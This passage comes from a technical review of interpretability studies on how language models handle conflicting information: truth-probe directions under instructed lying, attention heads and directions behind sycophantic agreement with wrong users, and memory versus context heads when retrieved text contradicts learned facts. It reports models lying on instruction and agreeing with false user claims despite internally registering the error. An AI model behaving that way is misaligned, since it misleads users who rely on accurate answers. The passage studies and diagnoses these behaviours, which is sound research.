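When the model is honest, *y* = *t*. The average activation is **a** + **b** for true statements and −(**a** + **b**) for false ones, so the direction from false to true is 2(**a** + **b**). When the model lies, *y* = −*t*, and the direction is 2(**a** − **b**). The dot product of the two directions is 4(|**a**|² − |**b**|²), because **a** · **b** = 0. Both have length 2√(|**a**|² + |**b**|²). Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives

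cosine = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²) / (|**a**|² + |**b**|²)

The truth signal can now stay fixed at |**a**| = 3 while the answer signal grows from layer to layer:

| Length of the answer signal, \|**b**\| | Cosine between honest and lying directions | Distance between average true and false activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 13.4 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 19.0 |

Although the truth signal stays constant, the honest and lying directions go from parallel to perpendicular to nearly opposite, as they did in Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues measured an average fall of 1.447 in the cosine between the two directions. Starting from a cosine of 1, a fall of that size would require an answer signal only about 1.6 times as long as the truth signal.

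The example also behaves like Jayabahu's probes. The score of a statement along the honest direction is proportional to *t*|**a**|² + *y*|**b**|². On a lie, this equals *t*(|**a**|² − |**b**|²), which has the opposite sign to *t* when the answer signal is longer than the truth signal. A probe along **a** alone is correct for both honest answers and lies. If the model gives every rival the same answer, *y* is constant and only *t* affects the ranking, so the honest probe doesn't reverse. Real probes are noisier and don't have to follow the differences between averages, but they show the same pattern.

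Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already described a similar structure with negation in place of lying. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one whose sign flips between affirmative and negated statements. Probes trained only on affirmative statements mix the two, which explains why they can fail on negated ones.

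### Measurements that could tell the two apart

Researchers need more than the honest and lying directions at a single layer to distinguish between these explanations. Half the sum of the two directions can always serve as a fixed truth signal, and half their difference as an answer signal, even if the network actually rotated the truth direction.

One option is to measure the lengths of the directions. In the example, a pure rotation would keep the distance between the average true and false activations at 6, while a growing answer signal more than triples it. Yang and colleagues report cosine similarity and classification accuracy, neither of which measures length. The measurement would have to correct for the general growth of activations with depth, which happens for unrelated reasons. In one Gemma model, Jayabahu found that their typical length rose from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer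 40. Adarsh and colleagues measured relative lengths as well as angles, and a study of lying could do the same.

A probe trained on honest answers and lies together can also test whether an instruction to lie completely reverses the truth direction. If it did, no single linear probe could read the truth correctly in both conditions. Jayabahu's scores of 1.000 make a complete reversal unlikely in those models. They are weaker evidence against a partial rotation, which would leave some direction that works for both. Jayabahu also didn't keep the second probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so its performance on both roles is unconfirmed.

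A sharper test would add a third instruction, such as to answer "True" to every statement. The answer signal would then be the same for true and false statements, so subtracting their averages would cancel it and leave a third direction that contains only the truth signal. If an answer signal explains the apparent rotation, the honest and lying directions should both move away from this third direction, on opposite sides. If the instruction to lie rotates the truth signal itself, the honest direction should stay close to the third direction while the lying direction turns away. The test would fail if the model stopped evaluating statements once its answer no longer depended on them.

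Failed lies, where the prompt asks for a lie but the model answers truthfully, offer a test with existing data. If the rotation comes from a signal for the answer the model actually gives, failed lies should show no rotation. If the truth representation itself rotates whenever the prompt asks for a lie, failed lies should show as much rotation as successful ones. Yang and colleagues found a smaller but still large rotation in failed lies, which falls between these predictions. With so few failures, the estimated directions can also differ through noise alone. The model might also compute the prescribed answer without giving it, in which case the answer signal would cause some rotation in failed lies too.

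Researchers can also choose tasks in which the truth does not determine the answer, such as lying in reply to an open question. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) solves a related problem by pairing each answer the model generates with a claim about whether it is correct, and having the probe detect whether that claim is accurate. Correct and incorrect answers appear equally often with accurate claims and with inaccurate ones, so the length or style of an answer predicts the label only at chance. To do better, the probe has to combine the claim with information about whether the answer is correct.

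Yang and colleagues' results show that the honest and lying directions diverge in Llama-3.1-8B and that a few attention heads can produce much of the change. They don't establish that the model's encoding of truth rotates, because the main analysis kept only the trials in which the model obeyed. In those trials, the model's answer always matched the truth in the honest condition and was always its opposite in the lying condition. The spatial task has the same structure, so a growing answer signal would produce rotation in both tasks, without any general operation for changing perspective.

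Lampinen and colleagues found that truth readings can reverse during a conversation for facts related to it, but mostly stay the same for unrelated facts. An answer signal would also explain this if the model's answers change on the conversation's topic but not on other things. The researchers also found that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. This is harder to explain with a fixed truth signal alone, although later layers may respond differently to the same signal as the conversation changes.

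## Agreeing with a user who is wrong

A user can create a knowledge conflict without giving an instruction, simply by stating a false belief. Suppose someone writes, "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I correct?" A model that answers "Canberra" when asked directly may still say yes. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

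A model may agree with a user who is wrong because it doesn't detect the error (*blind agreement*), or because later components produce agreement even though its activations register the error (*late override*). If blind agreement is correct, the model's activations will be much the same whether the user is right or wrong, and it will agree either way. Attention heads that normally distinguish true from false statements will not do so when a user makes the claim, and changing those heads will not affect agreement. If late override is correct, the heads will still distinguish true from false, and the truth will be readable from the activations even when the model agrees.

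The user's opinion could also influence how the model looks up the answer, so that "Canberra" never becomes the leading candidate. Or the model could treat the opinion as evidence and change its answer. To distinguish this from agreement meant only to please the user, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varies who makes a false claim and whether the user can see the model's answer. A model that agrees only to please the user should answer differently when the user can't see the reply.

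### Heads that respond to a false claim

Manav Pandey argues for late override in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, using evidence from twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the factual task, the model judges whether a similar statement is true or false. The two tasks use different questions, so an attention head can't rank highly in both just because it responds to a particular subject.

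Pandey scored each head by how much its output at the last prompt token depends on whether the proposed answer is right:

importance = ‖*W*_O(**v**_wrong − **v**_right)‖

Here **v** is the head's average internal output for wrong or right answers, and *W*_O is the matrix that turns it into the vector the head adds to the residual stream. Pandey compared the top √*N* heads from each task, where *N* is the number of heads in the model. Two unrelated rankings would share about one head at this cutoff.

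In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy (87%) were also among the top 15 for judging whether a factual statement is correct. The median overlap across models was 67%, and the lowest was 40%, in Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. When Pandey replaced Gemma's factual task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap fell to 5 of 15. In seven models, 25 to 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for instructed lying.

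To check that these heads also affect the answer, Pandey ranked heads by activation patching in three of the smaller models. The two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama overlap is more than chance, but much less than the 66% overlap in that model's original rankings.

Some overlap is unsurprising, because both tasks compare right and wrong answers to trivia questions. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that heads found this way probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. Their objection doesn't undermine the claim that the model registers the error. But the averages include prompts where the model corrects the user. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of wrong claims, so its signal could come mostly from the claims it rejected.

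Qwen3-8B provides better evidence. It agreed with every wrong claim in the test set, yet 25 of its top 34 heads were the same in both tasks. A probe trained to read whether the user was right also separated true from false statements in the factual task, with an AUROC of 0.85. If the model agreed with correct claims too, as seems likely, the probe couldn't have used the model's answer to tell right users from wrong ones. However, Qwen3-8B judged only 50% of the factual statements correctly, which is no better than guessing, so its behaviour doesn't show that it knew the answers, even though the truth was readable from its activations.

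### What happens without those heads

Pandey used path patching to test whether the shared heads are also connected in the same way in each task. This method measures the effect of individual connections, either between two heads or from a head directly to the output. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects in the sycophancy and factual tasks correlated at 0.993. In Phi-4, the correlations among sycophancy, factual judgement and instructed lying were between 0.988 and 0.995. A few very strong connections can dominate such correlations, so they don't show that every connection works alike. In Phi-4, however, patching from the shared heads restored 90 to 102% of the difference between the two runs, while patching from other heads restored almost none.

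Pandey then set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. Agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the factual task barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help the model disagree with a user who is wrong, but the model can do the factual task without them, perhaps by using backup heads.

Since silencing the heads makes Gemma agree more, they seem to carry a signal against the claim, and whatever overrides that signal must lie elsewhere. This fits poorly with Pandey's conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads instead reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. Silencing other heads with equally strong outputs had almost no effect on Qwen's answers, so the shared heads do matter there. Pandey attributes the opposite effects to how often each model agreed before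 silencing. Qwen already agreed 100% of the time, which explains why agreement couldn't rise, but not why it fell. The same ranking method may have found heads with different roles in the two models.

The heads probably don't detect the error themselves. In Gemma-2-2B, the most important heads attend mainly to the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong: punctuation, template tokens and the words "Am" and "correct". Information about the error must already be present at those tokens for the heads to pass it on.

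The information they pass on is also ambiguous. When Pandey applied the unembedding matrix to the shared direction in Gemma, one end favoured words such as "none" and "neither", and the other favoured "yep" and "agreed". The direction may therefore represent whether to reject the claim rather than whether the claim is false. Truth probes had the same problem in Jayabahu's game.

### Sharing heads without sharing a direction

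The same attention head can carry different signals in two tasks. Suppose a head adds the vector (3, 0) to two dimensions of the residual stream when a factual claim is wrong, and (0, 3) when the model disagrees with an opinion. Both vectors have length 3, so the head ranks equally highly in both tasks, but their cosine similarity is 0, so the head writes in a different direction for each task. Silencing the head would remove both signals, while ablating the first direction would remove only the first.

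Pandey found this pattern with claims that have no factual answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." In all five models, many of the top heads for such opinions were also among the top heads for sycophancy and factual judgement. But the direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value. For factual sycophancy and factual judgement, the most important heads wrote in more similar directions, with average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 across models.

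The factual and opinion directions probably differ because an opinion contains no factual error for the heads to detect, although the heads may carry judgements about statements more generally. In Llama-3.1-8B, 41 of the 100 sparse autoencoder features most associated with sycophancy were also among the top 100 for factual judgement, and 24 were among the top 100 for deciding whether a film review was positive. Part of the difference may also come from the experimental design, since the factual direction contrasts wrong with right claims, while the opinion direction contrasts disagreement with agreement.

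The shared heads do not have a consistent effect on opinions either. Silencing them reduced agreement by 6.5 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B but shifted Gemma-2-2B slightly towards agreement.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares conversations in which the model gave in to a user's pushback with conversations in which it held its position, for both facts and opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84, and a probe trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11 and the AUROC was 0.61. The two directions are therefore nearly perpendicular in some models but not all.

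*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares agreeing with a user who is wrong with agreeing with one who is right, using arithmetic and simple facts that the models got right when asked neutrally. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the directions for the two kinds of agreement fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25. Steering along the direction for agreeing with false claims made the model agree with them more often but had little effect on its agreement with true ones. The direction for praising the user was separate from both throughout.

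The result counts against blind agreement, because the network distinguishes replies that look the same. But without steering, the model almost never agreed with a false claim in this dataset, so the examples of sycophantic agreement seem to be scripted replies. It is easier to explain how a model could recognise that a scripted reply is wrong than how it could register an error and then agree with it anyway.

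### At 70 billion parameters

In Llama-3.1-70B, 57 of the top 72 heads for sycophancy were also among the top 72 for factual judgement. Replacing the outputs of all 57 with their averages changed agreement by only 3.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from replacing random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy. The model has 5,120 heads, and others can take over from the 57, as backup heads do. Replacing a head's output therefore can't show whether the head has no role or has many substitutes.

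Other interventions still had an effect. Copying the shared heads' activations from runs with a correct claim into runs with a wrong claim restored 13.1% of the difference between the two kinds of run, compared with 0.7% for random heads. Ablating the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, which removes the signal regardless of which heads wrote it, raised agreement by 10.5 points. The shared heads therefore carry part of a signal that affects the answer, but most of the difference must pass through other parts of the model.

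The logit lens results also changed with model size. Pandey compared trials in which a model accepted a wrong claim with trials in which it rejected one. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two peaked before the last layer and then shrank, while in Llama-3.1-70B it grew until the last layer. Pandey takes the earlier peak as a sign of late override in the small models. But under late override, accepted and rejected claims should look alike until late layers change the answer, and they already differ before that.

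According to Pandey, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B starts from the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B and differs only in its later training, so comparing the two can show what that training changed.

| Model | Agreement with wrong claims | Top heads shared by the two tasks | Rise in agreement after ablating the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39% | 57 of 72 | 10.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.5% | 51 of 72 | 27 points |

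Agreement fell to less than a tenth of its earlier rate, although most of the shared heads remained. Pandey concludes that the training masked the mechanism without removing it, and that the mechanism became easier to influence. But adding the rise after ablation to each model's starting rate gives about 50% agreement for the older model and 31% for the newer one. The newer model agrees less even without the direction, so the training must have changed something else as well.

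In smaller models, the internal signal that a claim is false is similarly separate from whether the model agrees with the claim. Pandey trained Mistral-7B to prefer replies that correct the user, which cut its agreement with wrong claims from 28% to 2%. A probe trained on sycophancy prompts still separated true from false statements almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.844 before the training and 0.836 after. Training can evidently change how a model responds to an error without removing the information about it. This isn't very surprising, since the model needs that information to judge statements in other settings.

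### What a stated opinion changes

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU, sometimes adding a user's opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B." The user's answer was always wrong, but the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions that the models couldn't answer correctly on their own.

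Whether the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert made little difference, changing agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Grammatical person mattered more, as agreement was 13.6 points higher on average when the user said "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the belief to someone else.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models ignore a user's expertise because they don't represent it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for the three levels of expertise pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.903 and 0.997. But the last layer mainly contains what the model is about to output, so the cosines could be just as high if an earlier layer represented the user's expertise and later layers didn't use it.

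The logit lens showed little preference between the answers in early layers. At around layers 16 to 19 of 32, the model began to favour the correct answer if the user gave no opinion. If the user did give one, the model began to favour the user's answer at that point instead, and the correct answer never had a clear lead. The model therefore doesn't seem to reach the correct answer and then override it, although the study's title suggests that it does.

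Wang and colleagues also patched activations between runs with and without an opinion, which changed agreement in both directions. In Llama they patched layer 32, the last layer, so the test gives little information about where the shift begins.

Chen and colleagues found an earlier stage in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, even with the answer moved to a different letter, but got wrong when a user's opinion was added. They then patched the run with the opinion by copying in the last token's residual stream from the run without it. In Llama, this began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. For comparison, they swapped the letters of two answers without adding an opinion, which also changes the correct letter. Patching into those runs had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last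 token several layers before the model selects an answer.

A small set of heads in these earlier layers carries the user's opinion. Probes on their outputs could detect the answer the user preferred but were poor at detecting the correct one. Ablating a few of these heads in Llama removed most of the sycophantic agreement and hardly affected accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads. The later heads that select the answer worked whether or not the user gave an opinion, and probes on them detected whichever answer the model was about to give. This fits source competition better than late override, because the opinion influences the choice before the model has settled on an answer.

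These heads do more than copy a letter or word. Chen and colleagues had users describe their answer instead of naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same, both in this test and when the model had to answer in its own words.

If the user only asks, "Are you sure?", the heads have no alternative answer to carry, and only four of the ten most important heads were the same as when the user suggested one. Several heads that mattered only for "Are you sure?" encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that they suppress it. They inferred this from probes and have not measured each head's effect on that answer's logit, the way researchers did for forbidden words in Llama 2.

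Larger commercial models also respond differently to opinions and bare challenges, at least in their behaviour. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven of them on moral questions and compared each challenge with the same conversation without it. Across ten of the models, how easily an opposing opinion changed a model's verdict was almost unrelated to how easily a bare challenge did (an average rank correlation of −0.01). A fairly confident opinion changed GPT-5-mini's verdicts by 38.1 percentage points and a mild challenge by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Nobody has looked inside these models for the two sets of heads, but a single tendency to agree would not easily produce such different rankings.

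### Three modes of agreement

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose that sycophancy has several modes, which correspond to different reasons why people agree with each other. They tested only Gemma-2-9B, using 948 situations in which someone puts social pressure on the speaker. For example, a manager praises a project that the speaker knows has serious flaws. A system prompt told the model to play one of three characters or a neutral one:

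- The *passive affiliative* character agrees to keep relationships warm.
- The *strategic ingratiation* character agrees and flatters to win approval.
- The *defensive conflict-avoidant* character agrees because disagreement feels risky.

The replies were hard to tell apart. A language model asked to identify the character from the reply, choosing among these four and a fifth that always insisted on accuracy, was right 57.8% of the time. Probes on Gemma's activations identified the character perfectly from layer 14 onward. This is weak evidence of separate modes, since each character had its own fixed system prompt and a probe could succeed by detecting traces of that text.

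Jain and colleagues checked for this with 80 new situations and no character descriptions. New probes identified the intended mode with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of situation, such as a vulnerable person, a chance of promotion or a hostile opponent, so the probes may have detected the situation instead of the mode. Probes trained with the character descriptions provide stronger evidence. They reached 81.7% accuracy at layer 22 on situations without them, compared with 33% for guessing, but only after the researchers corrected for an overall difference between the two sets of activations.

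The modes were less separate in the causal tests than in the probe results. Adding the main directions for strategic ingratiation to a neutral run recovered 98% of that mode's effect on average, compared with 86% for the passive affiliative mode and 40% for the conflict-avoidant one. The effect of the latter two varied enormously between situations. Removing a mode's directions had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. Like the heads in Llama-3.1-70B, the directions can influence the model's behavior, but other parts of the model can also produce it.

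Most attention heads also served all three modes. Of the 96 heads tested in six layers, 26 mattered more for the passive affiliative mode than for the other two, and none was specific to either of the other two. The test measured how much ablating a head changed the model's next-word predictions, so it doesn't show whether the model would have stopped agreeing.

Among the kinds of pressure tested, flattery and appeals to status produced the most sycophancy, and moral arguments the least. Flattery caused the largest shift in activations along the directions for strategic ingratiation, while group pressure caused the largest shifts along the directions for the other two modes. The heads specific to the passive affiliative mode were most active in emotional personal situations, but removing that mode's directions had the most effect under group pressure. Jain and colleagues conclude that different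 kinds of pressure act through different pathways, but the evidence supports different patterns of activity within largely shared mechanisms more clearly than it supports separate circuits.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies use the same word for different comparisons, which explains much of the apparent disagreement about whether sycophancy is one thing.

| Study | What it compares | What is shared | What differs |
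|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | Wrong and right claims | Many heads | The direction for opinions |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompts with and without an opinion | Heads across wordings of an opinion | Most of the leading heads for "Are you sure?" |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreement with false and true claims, and praise | An early direction for agreement | Later directions |
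| Baez and colleagues | Giving in and holding firm | The direction for facts and opinions in Gemma-3-12B | That direction in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Jain and colleagues | Agreeable and neutral characters | Most heads and a broad direction for agreement | Smaller, mode-specific directions |

Pandey's shared circuit is compatible with the separate modes found by Jain and colleagues, because the evidence for the circuit is mainly about heads and the evidence for the modes is mainly about directions. Both studies find that the same heads can write different signals. Pandey's questions also have correct answers, while many of the social situations Jain and colleagues use call for an honest opinion and involve no fact the model could know, so evidence of several ways to be agreeable in those situations doesn't show that a model has several ways to hide a fact.

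Pandey disagrees more substantially with Chen and colleagues about what happens to a model's knowledge of the correct answer when it agrees with a wrong user. Differences in their prompts may explain part of this. A user who asks "Am I correct?" is asking the model to judge a claim, and the model can register that "Sydney" is the wrong capital of Australia without retrieving "Canberra". A multiple-choice question asks the model to select an answer, and the user's opinion can influence that selection from the start. A model could therefore override its own judgement in the first case, but never form a clear preference for the correct answer in the second.

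Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could test this on that model. They would train a truth probe on neutral statements, then apply it only to replies in which the model agrees with a claim it rejects when asked plainly. If the probe still classifies the claim as false after the opinion heads have acted, the model represents the claim as false but agrees anyway. If the probe does so only when the opinion heads are ablated, the user's opinion interferes with the model's judgement of the claim.

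## Answering from a document that contradicts what the model learned

Many applications paste retrieved text into the prompt so that a model can use information it never saw in training. This text can contradict what the model learned. In the simplest experiments, the prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital of France. The model can answer "London" from the text or "Paris" from memory. Often the prompt doesn't specify which source to trust, so it is unclear which answer the model is supposed to give.

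### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built prompts that contradict what the model learned by pairing every country with the capitals of other countries. They tested small GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that some attention heads promote the memorised city while others promote the city in the text. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, located both kinds in models with up to 13 billion parameters and called them *memory heads* and *context heads*. According to *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of techniques for controlling how models use context, Jin, Cao and colleagues' method uses path patching to identify the heads responsible for each source, then prunes one kind to shift the model towards the other source.

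Rescaling multiplies a head's output by a number α before adding it to the residual stream. Pruning is the case α = 0, which removes the head's contribution entirely. Setting α = 2 doubles that contribution.

The scores below are illustrative and come from no real model. Suppose a memory head adds 4 to the logit of "Paris", a context head adds 6 to the logit of "London", and the rest of the network adds 2 to each. If these are the only possible answers, the probabilities are:

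| Intervention | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "London" | Probability of "London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 88% |
| Context head halved | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 27% |
| Memory head doubled | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 12% |
| Both | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.7% |

This is source competition, because each head promotes its own answer and neither lowers the logit of the other's answer. If the model had learned the fact well enough for the memory head to add 8, it would answer "Paris" without any intervention.

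### Heads that change roles

The example assumes that a head always supports the same source. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this assumption, mainly in Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They compared prompts containing a single false sentence with prompts that elaborate the same kind of false claim in a coherent passage.

Li and colleagues removed heads one at a time on questions about capitals. They identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the text's answer when the text was a single sentence. When the text was a passage, removing two of these four lowered that probability instead. For one of the two, in layer 9, removal raised the probability by 0.13 with a single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with a passage. The reversal doesn't depend on what the heads are called. Li and colleagues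 call all four "context heads", but by the usual definition they look more like memory heads, since removing them helped the text's answer in the single-sentence case.

Removing almost any whole layer made the memorised answer less likely when there was no conflict, but more likely after a coherent passage that contradicted it. A component's contribution therefore depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream.

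That dependence also means the effects of several interventions don't add up the way they do in the table. After a coherent passage, Gemma gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, selects only heads that have the same effect across different types of conflict. It runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run, so that changes to earlier heads can't distort the signal it adds. In most of their tests, JuICE controlled the answer better than pruning did. Some heads evidently push the answer in a consistent direction, even though the division into memory heads and context heads is unreliable.

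### When the text interferes with recall

In the table, the text has no effect on how strongly the model recalls "Paris", but Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* that text can affect recall. They studied models that accept both text and images, and traced the mechanism in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

Earlier work on factual recall found that MLP layers add facts about a person or place at the tokens that name it, and that attention heads near the end of the prompt then extract the requested fact. Paraselli and colleagues stopped the name's tokens from attending to the contradictory text, and the models shifted strongly towards the memorised answer. When they also restored the MLP outputs from the normal run, most of that shift disappeared. Attention to the text therefore seems to weaken recall in the MLP layers. In the earlier example,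 the text would both add 6 to "London" and reduce the 4 that memory adds to "Paris".

Photographs provided a further test, because these models take more layers to recognise what a picture shows. By then, much of the processing in the layers that recall facts is already finished. Gemma-3-12B gave a building's memorised location in only 2% of cases when the prompt named the building, but in 83% when the prompt showed a photograph of it instead. Copying the picture's late-layer activations back into the first layer made the models follow the text more often, as the explanation predicts. However, the difference between names and pictures varied widely by question and model, and was small in Gemma-3-27B.

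### Entropy neurons

Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. *Entropy neurons* write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so they barely change the ranking of words. They still affect how evenly the model spreads its probability, because the network normalises the residual stream before unembedding, and a large vector in one of these directions therefore shrinks all the logits together.

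In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons suppress the copying of false statements from the prompt. Each prompt contained a false statement followed by a repeat of its beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they replaced the activations of a few entropy neurons in the last layer with their average values.

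This changed whether the answer came from memory, the text or neither in only 0.1 to 1% of cases. In three of the models, almost no random set of the same number of neurons had as large an effect, but in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, 7 to 9% of random sets did.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying, but in most of the models, they did little to protect memorised answers. When the researchers ablated these neurons in Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of answers that had matched neither the text nor the model's memory switched to the text's answer. Only 0.5% of memorised answers switched, compared with 0.9% when the researchers ablated random neurons. Mistral-7B was the exception, with 2.2% of memorised answers switching to the text's answer. A neuron that only shrank all the logits equally couldn't change the top answer, so the switches probably come from the neurons' small direct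 effects on particular words.

### How far the early findings hold

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiments with capitals on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They studied the models' answers and used the logit lens, but did not retest individual heads.

A study of 31 models confirmed that larger models rely more on memory, although model families differ considerably. Yu and colleagues had also found that models rely more on memory for countries that appear more often in training data, which held for 17 of the 31 models but not for Qwen3-32B, the largest. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant had no consistent effect. On average, it increased reliance on memory by 21 percentage points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and reduced it by 13 points in Qwen3 models.

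The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised answer when the prompt continued in question-and-answer form, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. All the prompts were plain text without the template that chat software adds, so these rates may not apply to ordinary conversations.

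Irrelevant text can also change the answer. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. When the same passage came before the false statement, the share was 41%. An attention head that copied the most recent relevant text would produce the opposite pattern. The passage instead made many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models rely more on memory.

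These results are compatible with source competition, since wording could strengthen or weaken either source. They also make it risky to identify memory heads from a single prompt template. Under the logit lens, a clear preference for one answer appeared only in the second half of the network. This would also fit late override, which Pandey proposed for models that agree with a user who is wrong.

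Models sometimes answer from the document when they have no conflicting knowledge. GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors in the dataset, so they had no correct answer that could conflict with the text.

### Three regimes of conflict

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies disagree about how readily models follow documents partly because they place the models in different situations. The paper distinguishes three "regimes":

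- In *single-source updating*, the model receives a document and a question. The quality of the document should matter most.
- In *competitive integration*, the model has already given its own answer when the document arrives. How well it learned the fact should matter most.
- In *task-appropriate selection*, the instruction specifies whether to use the document or the model's own knowledge.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, many of them about films and other creative works, and measured how well known each fact was by its subject's Wikipedia page views. The "document" was a single false sentence. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer. The obscure and well-known columns each cover a third of the questions, and the last column comes from a separate test of 100 questions.

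| Model | Document alone: obscure | Document alone: well known | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: well known | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
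| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When a model had already answered, it gave the document's answer less often on well-known facts, by 21 to 31 percentage points in every model except Gemini. Llama also did this when it was given only the document, which the framework does not predict. When instructed to use only the document, all five models did so on essentially every question.

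Page views are an imperfect measure of knowledge. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so the document often contradicted a wrong guess. When the prompt included Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the document on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but on only 57% of those it had got right.

GPT-5.5 also followed the document more often when the user told it what it had answered earlier (98% of the time) than when that answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation (84%).

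The regimes classify situations rather than mechanisms, so one mechanism could produce all three patterns. Jeripity Venkata saw only the models' outputs, and cites memory heads and context heads as a possible basis without testing for them. A model's earlier answer, for example, gives the network a second piece of text to copy from, so some of the resistance could come from context heads. But copying alone wouldn't explain why models resist more on well-known facts, since the earlier answer is in the prompt for obscure facts too. An instruction could change how strongly memory or context influences the answer, or make the network use a different mechanism.

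Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) propose in *Task Matters* that the task determines which source should prevail. When they told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% if the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.5 may therefore have succeeded in ignoring documents in large part because they contained so little. A single false sentence, introduced with a warning that it might contain errors, is easier to dismiss than a realistic passage. Sun and colleagues also chose questions with more than one acceptable answer, on which a model may have less reason to keep its original answer.

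### Contradictions within memory

A model can also learn contradictory facts in training, so a conflict can exist without any document. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They continued training each model on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as which university the person attended. The researchers trained a second copy of each model on only one biography per person.

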